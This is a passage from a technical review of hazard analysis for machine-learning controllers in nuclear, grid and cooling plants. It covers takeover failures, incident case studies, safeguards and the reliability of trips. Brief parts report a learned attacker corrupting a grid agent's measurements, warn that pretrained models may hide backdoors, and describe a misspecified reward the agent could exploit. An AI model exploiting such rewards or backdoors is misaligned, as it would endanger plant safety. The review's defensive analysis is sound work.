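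Mascherona and colleagues published only part of their results, which may be why two cells are empty. Both gaps matter, because operators learn to ignore a machine that often requests a takeover without good reason, and a machine that takes over from a competent operator could be worse, for example if a faulty sensor makes it classify the operator as inactive. At Level 3 the person has authority to override the machine, yet the last action lets the machine override the person. A real design would need a rule for which of them prevails, and the published results do not include one.

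Mascherona and colleagues describe the person as always the fallback at Level 3, but several of the unsafe actions they list concern phases that only the machine can control safely. A person who takes over from a failing machine during such a phase takes on a task that they have already judged unsafe for people. The design would need another fallback, such as an automatic shutdown.

Returning control to the machine deserves as much attention as taking it away. After an operator has struggled with a disturbance, the plant may be in a state it seldom reaches under automatic control, which could well lie outside the range a learned controller was trained on. The software should therefore check the plant's condition before it takes control, and show the operator the result.

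### Causes in the AI, the person and the interface

Mascherona and colleagues divide the causes of these unsafe actions into three groups:

- AI: missing or incorrect feedback; loss of power, overheating or radiation damage to the hardware; wrong software requirements; gaps in the training data; too much data or too many tasks at once; wrong priorities; noise mistaken for a real signal.
- Person: too much or too little trust in the automation; lack of training or experience; distractions and physical conditions that slow the response.
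- Interface: a display that presents the triggers, the process or the automation badly, or that something has blocked or switched off.

Most of the causes in the AI group would also appear in an analysis of a conventional control program. The clear exception is gaps in the training data, which can defeat two protections together. In an unfamiliar condition, the AI may choose a bad action and also miss the trigger that should have prompted a takeover. The discrepancy checker in NAMAC, the reactor advice system, had a similar weakness.

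One summary covers the causes of all the unsafe actions, so a reader cannot tell which causes would delay a request and which would make an operator take over too early, although these problems need different remedies. The recommendations are equally general: structured takeover procedures with redundancy, better training and displays, and measures to stop operators relying too much on the AI.

Mascherona and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They assume that AI is suitable in principle for controlling a reactor, and their control actions are not tied to any design. The analysis relies on present knowledge of AI, leaves out unforeseen behaviour, and may have missed causes. They also consider it only the first step in what a plant would need. UK law requires owners to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. To meet that standard, the researchers would follow the hazard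 analysis with established good practice, then safety margins and layers of defence, and finally, if required, estimates of probability.

A handover has a deadline, like the water valve in the two-valve reactor. Nobody can work out that deadline from a generic list, because how late is too late depends on the specific reactor.

### Arkansas Nuclear One, April 2010

Mascherona and colleagues' example of a failed transfer comes from Unit 1 of Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power plant. Entergy, which operates the plant, described the event in its report to the regulator, *Automatic Reactor Protection System Actuation that Resulted in a Reactor Trip* (2010). On 25 April 2010, the reactor was running at about 19.5% of full power after refuelling. Its neutron instruments showed about 30% because staff had set them to read high during earlier tests. A technician was about to calibrate them downwards,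 one channel at a time.

The plant's control system moved the control rods automatically to keep the measured power on target. It treated a change in the readings as a change in power, so the procedure required an operator to put two stations in manual first, one for reactor demand and one for the rods. The technician announced that they were ready to put the control system in manual, without naming the stations. The operator replied that it was in manual. That was true of the demand station, but the rod station was still in automatic. Nobody checked, and the technician signed off the step.

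When the technician moved a test switch on the second channel, the control system registered a large shortfall in power and withdrew rods for 38 seconds. Indicated power rose from 30% to 49.55%. One protection channel tripped on high power and another on high coolant pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. The power trip was set at 50%, and all the rods went in, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 27, 2010* (2010). If the instruments' error stayed proportional, true power reached only about 32%. Entergy judged the risk insignificant.

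Mascherona and colleagues cite the NRC's Information Notice 2011-02, which the agency's *Information Notices* page dates to 31 January 2011. Their one-sentence account agrees on the main points with the draft notice attached to Beaulieu's *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event* (2010). The transfer to manual was incomplete, and power and coolant pressure rose within about 40 seconds. In *Non-Concurrence Process*, Criscione formally objected only to the draft's treatment of a different plant.

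The draft also states that the operators did not have time to finish diagnosing the rod withdrawal and intervene, and that the automatic protection system ended the event without the human fallback. Mascherona and colleagues leave this out, and it bears directly on their argument.

The Arkansas incident is good evidence that an incomplete transfer can be dangerous, but it fits the published STPA less well. The plant's control system contained no AI and responded to a misleading signal as its designers intended. The transfer was a routine step before maintenance and was not prompted by a fallback trigger. The misunderstanding arose between two people, whereas each of the seven control actions in the STPA involves a person and a machine. The STPA's list of causes also does not include poor communication among staff. An analyst would have to add the technician to the control structure to find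 this scenario.

The event also shows that a control system and a protection system can depend on the same instruments. The rod control responded to a false reading from a protection channel that was out of service while the technician calibrated it. The reactor still tripped because other channels were working, including one that responded to pressure, which the calibration did not affect. If a learned controller shares sensors with the protection system, a hazard analysis should look for faults that could affect both.

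Operators sometimes complete the transfer to manual control but still cannot keep the reactor running. The blog post *Junk Plant ANO* (2016) reprints an official report of an event at the same unit in December 2015, when feedwater flow began to oscillate during an automatic power reduction. Operators switched the control system to manual and tried to damp the oscillations, then tripped the reactor by hand at about 43% power because an automatic trip was imminent.

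Operators can also take over by accident. According to the NRC's *Lapses in Operator Fundamentals*, operators in March 2019 were trying to adjust a generator's reactive power, which affects grid voltage, when they mistakenly switched its voltage regulator from automatic to manual.

### When a human-AI system needs analysis

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) argues that analysts should ask when it is necessary to analyse a team of people and AI before asking how to do it. Bye works on human factors in nuclear plants at the Norwegian research institute IFE, and presented the paper in July at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment.

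The answer depends on the control loop, which Bye defines as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time. Operators are part of this loop. The table gives Bye's view of the places where a plant might use AI.

| Place | Example | Bye's view |
|---|---|---|
| Basic process control | A controller for the level in a tank | Possible with limited inputs and outputs, testing and backup safety systems |
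| Safety loop | Emergency shutdown | Not ready for AI |
| Control room | Filtering alarms, diagnosing faults, guiding procedures | Needs tests with operators, who must understand what the AI is for |
| Control without the control room | A fully autonomous plant | Perhaps on a satellite or the moon; ordinary plants will probably still need human oversight |
| Outside the control loop | Planning maintenance, searching reports of past events | Fewer rules, because people have time to check the results |

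In the tank example, a machine-learning agent in the chemical industry took over control of a tank level that a conventional PID controller could not handle. Bye reports that the agent worked perfectly once trained. He takes the example from a 2024 talk by van der Bijl of Yokogawa, who also presented *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*. The agent may therefore be the controller at Yokkaichi, but Bye does not name the plant.

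Bye judges whether a nuclear plant could use such an agent by asking the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. To address the first two, Bye proposes confining the agent to a few inputs and outputs and testing it for its intended use. Bye relies on backup safety systems to deal with the consequences.

Restricting what an AI agent can control is a good safeguard, but it does not show what can go wrong. An agent that controls a single valve can still empty a tank, and the effect depends on what the tank supplies. If it feeds a pump that cools other equipment, a HAZOP team would need to trace the effects of "less level" through the pump to the equipment it cools. Testing also has limits because nuclear process control requires very low failure rates, which Bye puts at around one in a million. Demonstrating that rate with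 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure.

Bye also warns that a system can enter the control loop without anyone changing its software. A language model that searches old event reports for engineers is outside the loop, but it enters the loop and becomes subject to the stricter requirements if the control room starts using it for live advice. An owner who reviews hazards only when the software changes would miss this. Maintenance also connects offline work to operation, because a mistake made offline can leave a hidden fault that appears only when the plant is running.

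### Two starting points

Mascherona and colleagues start with a person and an AI already sharing control, and ask how the transfer between them could fail. Bye starts with the AI's place in the plant and the worst harm it could cause there. For the tank controller, Bye would first examine the controller's limits and the backup protection, while Mascherona and colleagues would first ask how an operator finds out that the AI is malfunctioning and whether that operator can take over.

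Bye's question should come first because the answer shows how much depends on the takeover. If an independent trip can make the plant safe on its own, a failed takeover may only lead to some lost production. If the safety case relies on an operator acting within two minutes, the takeover needs the kind of detailed analysis that Mascherona and colleagues propose. However, a shutdown can also be dangerous, as the overcooling hazard at the MARVEL microreactor shows.

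Bye mostly offers questions and principles and does not list hazards. The STPA would fill some of that gap. Suppose one AI filters control-room alarms and another controls the process. If the filter hides an alarm that is also a fallback trigger, the operator will not know to take over. Bye's scheme puts the filter in the control room and the controller in basic process control, so an analyst who examined them separately could miss the connection. A control structure that included both would show the connection.

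The two papers also differ on whether AI brings new kinds of failure. Bye suspects that it may not bring any that other automation lacks, because a person's role matters more than the technology behind the screen. The STPA's list of causes mostly supports that view. The main exception is gaps in the training data, which are serious because the operator may not know where they are and the AI may not detect them.

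Analysts have good reason to begin with the whole system when nobody can fully verify the AI component, and others share this view. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that a system can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) criticize the shift in attention from safe use of AI to safe AI.

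### How much a human fallback is worth

A rough calculation can test the idea that a learned controller is acceptable if a person can take over. Suppose the controller makes one dangerous error a year and requests a takeover in 95% of those cases, and the operator relies on that request and then acts correctly nine times in ten, which is HSE's usual assumption for a safety action. The takeover then works in 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of cases, so an error goes uncorrected about once every seven years.

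Better training would have a limited effect because the operator is never told of 5% of the errors. Even at HSE's best figure of one human failure in a hundred, an error would get through about once in 17 years. An independent trip that fails on one demand in a hundred would, by itself, let an error through once in 100 years. Combining the trip with the original operator would extend this to about once in 690 years, provided that they fail independently. On these assumptions, the operator is well worth having, but the trip provides most of the protection.

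Operators' share of control could shrink over time. Bye doubts that people can intervene well after a long period of only watching, and asks whether a generation that has only ever watched will have the skills. At Yokkaichi, operators who were free to stop the AI phoned to ask whether they should. Some microreactors may have nobody on site to take over. Bye still wants people in the control loop, because some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong. That is a good reason to keep them, but it means relying on people in rare and unfamiliar situations, where Bye expects their skills to be weakest.

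Bye proposes designing the operator's role from the beginning and testing it in simulation. Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could give operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them alert. This might work well in a training simulator, but in a live control room, an operator who accepted bad advice could cause the kind of event the exercise was meant to prevent.

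Engineers could also use a simulator to test whether an operator could take over in time. The time an operator needs to notice a problem, understand it and act must be shorter than the time before the plant reaches a limit. At Arkansas, the whole event took 38 seconds. Mascherona and colleagues suggest automated reactor start-up for their next case study, which would be a good choice because engineers could measure both times at each stage and identify where only an automatic shutdown would be fast enough.

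## Power grids and large cooling plants

Nobody seems to have published a HAZOP or STPA of a learned controller running on a power grid. The closest studies analyse conventional grid controllers, review proposals for AI in small grids, or test learned systems on bad data in simulation. Operators have more experience with learned controllers in cooling plants. In 2018, Google announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, and listed eight safeguards. Researchers later tried a similar system in two commercial facilities.

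### How a grid differs from a plant

Operators can usually shut down a chemical plant in an emergency, but grid operators do not have that option, because a loss of supply is one of the outcomes a hazard analysis should prevent. Disconnecting some customers may keep the rest supplied, but someone has to decide quickly which ones to disconnect.

*Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) describes the timescales of control in a microgrid, a small network that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. Local controllers correct voltage and frequency in less than a second, using only their own measurements. A central controller balances generation, storage and demand over periods of up to an hour, and the main grid's management system plans further ahead. An operator could supervise the slower levels, but no one can approve commands that take effect in under a second.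 Microgrids also lack the buffers of a large grid, so a disturbance affects them more.

Many controllers act on the same wires at once. Suppose each controller on a street measures the same voltage error e and issues a command that would remove a tenth of it. Ten controllers together remove the whole error, but twenty-five overcorrect and leave an error of −1.5e. When all twenty-five respond to that, the next error is 2.25e, and the voltage swings further each time. Each controller is working as designed, so an analyst who studied only one would miss this hazard.

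### The nearest hazard analyses

In *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification*, Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues (2023) list voltage swings as one of five hazards in a local distribution network. They used STPA-SafeSec, a version of STPA that also covers cyberattacks. Their control structure has three loops that affect the voltage: a controller at the substation adjusts it directly, the substation signals buildings to feed in less solar power, and the buildings' solar inverters adjust reactive power.

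The analysis found that a late command to the inverters could make the voltage oscillate, which could damage equipment or destabilise the grid. The command may be late because a measurement was delayed, for example when a home's wireless network is too slow or an attacker jams it. Smith and colleagues specified a laboratory test of this scenario. The tester varies the length of the delay, the building where it occurs and the number of buildings, then measures the voltage along the line.

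These controllers follow written rules, but the scenario would apply equally to learned ones. Turning the scenario into a test would be even more useful for learned controllers, because engineers can calculate how a written rule responds to a delay but usually have to run experiments to find out how a neural network does.

The closest analysis for energy storage is an older paper, Rosewater and Williams's *Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage* (2015). They applied STPA to a grid battery, whose dangers include fire and toxic gas, but did not consider a learned controller.

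Gazos and colleagues do consider AI, although they reviewed research papers and did not analyse or test a particular microgrid. They combined Leveson's accident theory with two theories of how organisations handle risk, and examined three functions:

| Function | Possible benefit of AI | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Gives other controllers more time to react | Underestimates demand and misleads every function that uses the forecast |
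| Fault detection | Recognises more kinds of fault | Responds too slowly, or misses faults absent from its training data |
| Energy management | Coordinates generators, storage and demand | Protects customers who used to be critical instead of those who are now |

Adding or removing a generator changes the network's layout, so the fault detector needs retraining each time. Retraining can introduce errors, and a model trained on new data may lose what it learned from the old data. Gazos and colleagues suggest keeping simpler, faster protection devices alongside a central AI.

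Gazos and colleagues' most useful warning is that the papers they reviewed did not discuss what happens when an energy manager and the forecaster and fault detector it depends on all use AI. Japan's plant guidelines have the same gap, since engineers following them assess connected learned systems separately. Gazos and colleagues recommend mapping the dependencies between AI modules and monitoring them in service.

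*Learning to control in power systems* (Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) discusses four general safety problems of learned grid control and illustrates them with case studies of frequency regulation and distribution networks.

Guidance for utilities is also starting to appear. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) sets out five steps for organisations, from assessing the consequences of using AI to choosing engineering safeguards. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is recruiting members for an initiative that covers safe fallback, monitoring and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. The initiative separates a supplier's claims from evidence about the utility's own installation, which is sensible because the hazards depend on both the product and the installation. Neither the workbook nor the initiative analyses a particular controller.

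### Feeding bad data to a grid assistant

AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, expects people to remain accountable while AI supports their decisions. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project's evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios and uses software that simulates failures and cyberattacks.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, report tests of this kind. They studied a reinforcement-learning agent that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how the lines connect at substations. In the intended use, a dispatcher checks the network every five minutes, receives a recommendation with its predicted effect, and decides whether to accept it. The tests changed the agent's measurements but not the simulated grid itself, in three ways:

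- Random faults made a reading vanish or become wrong, for half an hour on average.
- A calculated attack altered readings by up to 10% to make the agent's best action look worse. Tjhay and colleagues cite research showing that a grid's usual data checks cannot detect changes of that size.
- A second learning program chose when and how to attack.

With a 20% chance of a new random fault at each step, the simulated grid survived about 95% as long as it did with good data. But the agent often took more actions to get the same result, and unnecessary switching can be costly. The calculated attack did little harm, but the learned attacker reduced survival time to less than 30% of normal.

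The learned attacker probably did so much more damage than the constant random faults because of when it changed decisions. It changed about 53 decisions in 1,000 and the faults changed about 34, a gap too small to explain the difference in damage.

The tests are harsher than the intended use in one respect, because no dispatcher could reject the agent's choices. Some of the learned attacks were also crude, since the program could replace readings with zero or a huge number, which a real control room's data checks would probably catch. But none of the tests included delayed measurements, the cause that Smith and colleagues had identified. The simulated grid had only 14 connection points, and Tjhay and colleagues have yet to set the scores an agent would need for certification.

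### Limits instead of hazards

Most research on safe learned control in power systems, like that on chemical reactors, starts from limits the controller must not break. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) expresses the field's safety requirements as mathematical constraints. Penalizing a controller for breaking such limits may not be enough to keep it within them. In a simulation of frequency regulation, *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021) found that a neural network trained with penalties stayed within its limits during training but broke them in testing.

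*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch* (2022) comes closer to a hazard analysis because it starts from a specific event, the disconnection of a microgrid from the main grid, and turns it into a constraint on how the controller schedules power. Learned control of larger grids is less mature. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems designed with grid operators, reports that existing methods struggle with long planning horizons and strict physical limits.

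*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned system in use at four coal-fired power stations in China, where it recommends combustion settings. Combustion at such a station involves 70 to 100 main control variables. The system learned from operating records and from a simulator fitted to those records. Its reward gives 80% of the weight to efficiency and 20% to lower nitrogen oxide emissions.

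Training penalises the controller for breaking limits on load, pressure and temperature, using weights chosen by experts, and keeps the expected total penalty below a threshold. This still allows rare, severe violations. If the threshold is 1, the controller may break a limit badly enough to earn a penalty of 100, provided it does so in no more than 1% of cases. It may also incur the whole allowed penalty on furnace pressure if it keeps within the other limits. Operators use the output only for reference, so they can reject a bad setting if they recognise it.

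### Google's step to direct control

From 2016, an AI system gave operators at Google's data centres recommendations on cooling. Operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, so they asked whether the system could make the savings without them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the autonomous system that followed.

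Every five minutes, Google's cloud software receives readings from thousands of sensors in a data centre. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the software selects the most efficient action that satisfies its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the action again before executing it. Google confined the AI to a narrow operating range. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%.

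Gamble and Gao do not explain which hazard each safeguard is for. The second column below gives the likely hazard, and the third gives a question that a HAZOP or CHAZOP team might still ask.

| Safeguard | Hazard it probably addresses | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| Discard actions in which the AI has low confidence | A bad choice in unfamiliar conditions | Can the AI be confident and wrong? |
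| Check each action in the cloud and again on site | A command outside the operators' limits | Can a series of permitted commands do harm? |
| Monitor the safety limits continuously | Conditions that become unsafe after a permitted command | How quickly does the monitor react? |
| Switch automatically to a neutral state after a violation | An AI that stays in control after breaking a limit | Is the neutral state safe on the hottest day? |
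| Make the switch smoothly | A sudden change in the cooling equipment | Is a smooth switch fast enough in an emergency? |
| Keep the cloud and the plant in constant communication | Control based on old data or old commands | What does the plant do when the link fails? |
| Keep conventional rules as a backup | No working controller once the AI has stopped | Do the rules still suit the plant after modifications? |
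| Let operators override the AI | Problems that the automatic checks miss | How would an operator notice? |

The on-site check and the conventional rules are probably the strongest safeguards, because they can work without the cloud software. The conventional rules are also a better fallback than the one at Yokkaichi, where stopping the AI meant returning to manual control. Still, the on-site check protects only against dangers that someone anticipated when setting its limits.

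One of Google's operators praised the AI for using winter weather to make colder water than normal. A HAZOP team would apply the guide word "less" to the water temperature and ask about freezing and condensation. Google may well have asked such questions internally, but it does not appear to have published a hazard analysis for the list. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the AI's operating range as the technology matured, which would require a new review each time.

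### Trials in two commercial facilities

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building management company Trane describe a related system in far more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The system set temperatures, flows and the number of running pumps at a university's cooling plant and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. It alternated daily with Trane's conventional rules for three months at each site. Compared with those rules, it reduced energy use by about 9% at the university and 13% at the complex.

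*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data-centre system without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the data-centre one. The data-centre system chooses actions using learned predictions, so the hazard analysis would be much the same whether or not the system counts as reinforcement learning.

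The system had to keep its commands within 59 limits and the plant's condition within another 24, such as a maximum water temperature. It could guarantee the command limits by discarding any command that broke them, but for the plant limits it had to predict how the plant would respond. Ten networks made each prediction, and the system allowed a wider margin when their results differed.

The ten networks could agree closely and still be wrong about what a command would do, because they all learned from the same records. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant in those records, so the early models learned to ignore the commands and predict from the plant's condition alone. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the fault. The researchers found it by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then selected the inputs more carefully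 and trained the models only on data from the AI's own operation.

That data came partly from experiments on the working plant. The system made a decision every five minutes, and for 5% of them, or about 14 a day, it tried a promising action whose effect was uncertain. It also retrained every day, so a hazard study would do better to start from the limits on commands, which applied to every model.

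Some combinations of limits left no permitted command, and control then returned to Trane's rules. The system also lost control if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, and a person had to switch it back on. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but struggled to list every limit in advance. Luo and colleagues do not report using HAZOP guide words to help managers list them.

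Thermometers also drifted. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C). The system learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F at the pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, but it creates two hazards. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would make the water 2°F too warm until the system adapted. If the pipe's thermometer was the faulty one, the water was already too warm and the system could not detect it.

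Both trials ran outside the hottest and coldest parts of the year, and the 2026 survey treats them as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near capacity and the plant has the least spare cooling to make up for a bad command.

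## What the analyses cover and what they leave out

The table compares the main cases. Its last column shows whether the controller that operated was the one analysts examined, with the same authority over the plant.

| Case | Controller | Authority | Method of analysis | Hazard list published? | Did the analysed version run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Reinforcement learning | Closed loop | Japanese guidelines | Two risk items in a summary | No, the assessment covered advisory mode |
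| Kawasaki units | Learned forecasts | Closed loop | Japanese guidelines, probably with a HAZOP | Two risk items in a summary | Same authority, but the model has probably changed |
| Simulated chemical plants | Language models | Set targets for ordinary loops | Fault and disturbance tests | Test scenarios only | In simulation |
| Delivery drone | Reinforcement learning | Full control | RL-STPA | For one phase of flight | In simulation, before retraining |
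| NAMAC reactor adviser | Neural networks | Advisory, with a call for shutdown | Error measurements | No | In simulation |
| Four-division trip system | Programmed logic | Automatic shutdown | RESHA | Yes | Demonstration design |
| MARVEL engines | Programmed logic | Automatic stop and operator commands | STPA | Yes | Design study |
| Small modular reactors | Unspecified AI | Shared with an operator | STPA | Partly | No specific controller |
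| Holos-Quad drums | Reinforcement learning | Closed loop | Performance tests | No | In simulation |
| PUR-1 control rod | Reinforcement learning | Closed loop | Description of safeguards | No | No analysis to compare |
| Grid switching agent | Reinforcement learning | Advisory, but tested without a dispatcher | Tests with bad data | Types of bad data only | In simulation |
| Local voltage control | Written rules | Closed loop | STPA-SafeSec | Yes | Laboratory test specified |
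| Google data centres | Neural networks | Closed loop | List of safeguards | No | No analysis to compare |
| Two commercial cooling plants | Reinforcement learning | Closed loop | Limits on commands and conditions | No | Retrained daily |

Learned controllers have moved real equipment without a person's approval in five of these cases: Yokkaichi, Kawasaki, PUR-1, Google's data centres and the commercial cooling plants. Only the two Japanese cases have a published assessment by a stated method, and the summaries from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency give just two risk-avoidance items for each. The fullest hazard lists for reactors concern programmed logic or an unspecified AI.

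The mismatch at Yokkaichi was foreseeable, because Yokogawa had planned since 2020 to test direct control.

### Why a hazard may be missing

If a published analysis does not list a hazard, the analysts may have overlooked it, left it out on purpose, relied on the plant's main HAZOP to cover it, or kept it confidential. These reasons have very different implications for safety, but readers cannot tell from the list which one applies.

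Deliberate exclusions are the easiest to recognise because analysts often declare them. The Liaison Council, for example, excludes harm that the changes in equipment and procedures accompanying a new AI component could cause even if the component is reliable. It leaves that harm to the owner's change management.

The Kawasaki refinery probably relies on the main HAZOP. *On Best Practice of Quality Management for ML-Based Systems* (Maruyama, 2024) describes an automatic operation system at an oil refinery, almost certainly the one at Kawasaki. The developers used a HAZOP to set a permitted range for valve openings and monitored the system to keep it within that range. The HAZOP may therefore cover many hazards that the two-item summary omits.

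HAZOP worksheets are usually internal documents, so when a published analysis omits a hazard, outsiders can rarely tell whether the team kept it confidential or never considered it. An owner could show what the team considered by listing the deviations it studied with the learned controller in place, without revealing details of the process.

An analyst would look for at least nine hazards in a study of a learned controller.

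### Wrong readings and unfamiliar conditions

A sensor that reads slightly low is harder to detect than one that fails completely, because its reading is believable rather than zero or off the scale. The controller then corrects an error that does not exist, as with the faulty pressure sensor in Vyas and Mercangöz's 2026 simulation.

Sensor faults are standard causes in a HAZOP, so the main studies of the Japanese plants probably include them. But a team that studied the old controls would have traced each reading to the few loops that used it. The butadiene system at Kawasaki uses 363 sensors and moves nine valves, so one wrong reading may now affect valves that aren't linked to that sensor in any drawing. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), advises developers to include failures of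 other equipment, such as sensors, in the training data, because real operating records contain few of them.

Operation outside the trained range has received more attention. The developers at Kawasaki, NAMAC and Google all check for it in some way. The 2024 tests of the DARE filter show the need for this, because the temperature predictions were wrong more often when the fuel was hotter or cooler than in training.

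Adelard nevertheless warns against relying heavily on such checks, because developers build them from the same data as the controller. If the records include months with a faulty sensor, for example, the check will treat the faulty readings as normal. Adelard wants analysts to examine thoroughly what would happen if an unfamiliar condition led to a wrong output. The companies at Kawasaki set a requirement for the rate of missed conditions, but their summary does not describe what the valves would do after a miss.

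### Rewards that leave out a safety variable

A reward that penalises steam use but omits the liquid level favours a controller that saves steam by letting the level drift. Under Adelard's useful test, a reward is sound only if meeting all the requirements also earns the highest reward.

The reward in the 2024 STPA-RL study failed that test because the agent could earn a point for opening the platform door while the train was moving, which was clearly an oversight.

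Outsiders cannot apply the test to Yokkaichi because the companies have not published the reward function. They may consider it commercially valuable. A system trained by supervised learning needs the same scrutiny if it optimises something. The performance target at Kawasaki expresses production and energy use as a single sum of money, and the published requirements address safety only through separate limits and checks.

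### Start-up, shutdown and slow change

A continuously operating unit spends little time starting up or shutting down. If it runs for 8,000 hours a year and has two 24-hour start-ups, the start-ups account for 0.6% of its operating data. During start-up, temperatures and flows pass through ranges they otherwise never reach, and staff may have set instruments differently.

Such transitions cause problems even without AI. Examples include the feedwater oscillations at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2015 and the overcooling hazard that led to MARVEL's 2025 redesign.

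Neither Japanese summary lists start-up or shutdown. The owners may deliberately exclude both by switching the controller on only when the unit is steady. Excluding them would require a safeguard, such as an interlock that keeps the controller off until conditions have settled.

Programmers can usually show which functions a correction to ordinary code affects, but they cannot do this after retraining a network. Adelard notes that even reordering the same training data can significantly affect the result. Owners would therefore have to retest the whole model after retraining, and might have to repeat the hazard analysis if the tests revealed new errors. Adelard considers a controller that keeps learning in service justifiable only where the plant could tolerate anything the controller might do.

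A plant also changes when nobody retrains the model, because heat exchangers foul and instruments drift. In one of the commercial cooling plants, the system had adapted to a difference between two thermometers' readings, so a technician who corrected one thermometer could have made the water too warm for a while. Owners have to catch such effects through change management, which the Liaison Council leaves to them.

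### Other controllers and attackers

Two controllers can work against each other even when each acts reasonably. In Alhazmi's 2026 simulations, a language model intervened in a disturbance that the ordinary control loops would have corrected on their own, and a vessel drained. Adelard considers interactions between different AI systems likely to be unpredictable because neither can completely model the other.

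Smith and colleagues traced a hazard through the interactions of three voltage-control loops, but those loops used written rules rather than machine learning. The Japanese guidelines largely exclude hazards from interactions between learned systems, because engineers assess each connected system separately. A line-by-line HAZOP may also miss them.

Tampering can begin before the controller reaches the plant. Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, and Adelard warns that such a model may contain a backdoor that causes wrong behaviour only in specific circumstances. Ordinary tests could easily miss such a backdoor. An attacker can also alter the controller's measurements during operation. In the 2025 tests of a grid switching agent, a machine-learned attacker cut the simulated grid's survival time to less than 30% of normal.

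The studies of MARVEL, local voltage control and PUR-1 also covered attacks, but the Liaison Council's guidelines leave out cyber security. Secrecy is easier to defend for attacks than for any other hazard on the list, because a published account of how to mislead a controller would help an attacker. An owner can still disclose that someone has done the analysis.

### Operators' skill and shared sensors

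Operators who rarely run a process by hand become worse at it, and they may not notice until they have to take over. Adelard lists deskilling as a result of relying too much on AI. It also argues that operators cannot properly take responsibility for an AI's output unless they could do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Operators at Yokkaichi need this ability because their fallback is manual control.

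The nearest evidence of operators losing manual skill is that Yokkaichi operators called in early 2022 to ask whether they could stop the AI. The calls show hesitation, but they came within 35 days, probably too soon for anyone's skill to have faded. A better test would have operators run the column by hand in a simulator every year and compare the results. The companies had little reason to consider this hazard in their 2021 assessment, because operators would still have made every decision. The hazard arose when the controller took over the valves, and a new assessment at that point should have included it.

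It is dangerous for a controller to share sensors with the safety system because one wrong reading can cause a bad command and keep the safety system from detecting the effect. At Arkansas Nuclear One in April 2010, the rod control system acted on a false reading from a protection channel, and the reactor tripped only because other channels were working.

RESHA's fault tree would probably reveal such a dependency. The Japanese guidelines also partly cover it, since they require engineers to show that an independent safety system is reliable before taking it into account. Vyas and Mercangöz excluded the hazard from their simulation by having the interlocks use the true pressure.

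### How much an independent interlock excuses

Plant owners can reasonably answer much of this list by pointing to independent safety systems. An independent high-temperature trip on the two-valve reactor responds to high temperature whether the cause is a wrong reading, a poor reward or an attack on the controller, so it can protect against causes that no analyst has thought of. The Liaison Council accepts this reasoning, saying that engineers may not need to set any risk-avoidance requirement for the AI where safety systems independent of it already protect the plant.

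Relying on a safety trip to protect against a controller's errors works only if the danger appears in something the trip measures. This approach does not cover metal fatigue from temperature swings within the trip's limits, or a power grid where disconnecting customers is itself a loss. It also assumes that the controller does not trigger the trip too often.

Suppose hidden faults, such as a stuck relay, disable the reactor's trip at a rate of λ per year. Staff test the trip every T years and repair any fault they find, and the controller needs it D times a year. An accident happens if the controller needs the trip between a fault and the next test. The average rate is

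accidents per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

With λ = 0.02 and a test every year, the trip is out of action about 1% of the time. An accident would happen about once in 1,000 years if the old controller needed the trip once in ten years, but about once in 55 years if the learned controller needs it every month.

In this model, accidents cannot happen more often than the faults, which occur once in 50 years. The new controller still makes accidents about 19 times as frequent, although the trip has not changed. If the trip instead failed at random on a fixed share of demands, the new controller would make accidents 120 times as frequent.

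Reactor trips can add risk even when they work every time. At MARVEL, the engines must stop after each trip to avoid overcooling the reactor. If the engines failed to stop after one trip in 1,000, a new controller that raised the number of trips from one a year to one a month would increase the frequency of overcooling from once in 1,000 years to about once in 83. More generally, Adelard says that unnecessary trips may cancel the benefit of introducing AI.

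Adelard also objects to relying on output limits alone, because if every output within the limits is safe, a random number generator would be as safe as the AI. The owner must still show that the AI is preferable to a conventional controller. Owners can check part of this by counting how often each interlock acts before and after installing the AI. The companies at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki have not published such counts.

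### Outside views of what an analysis should contain

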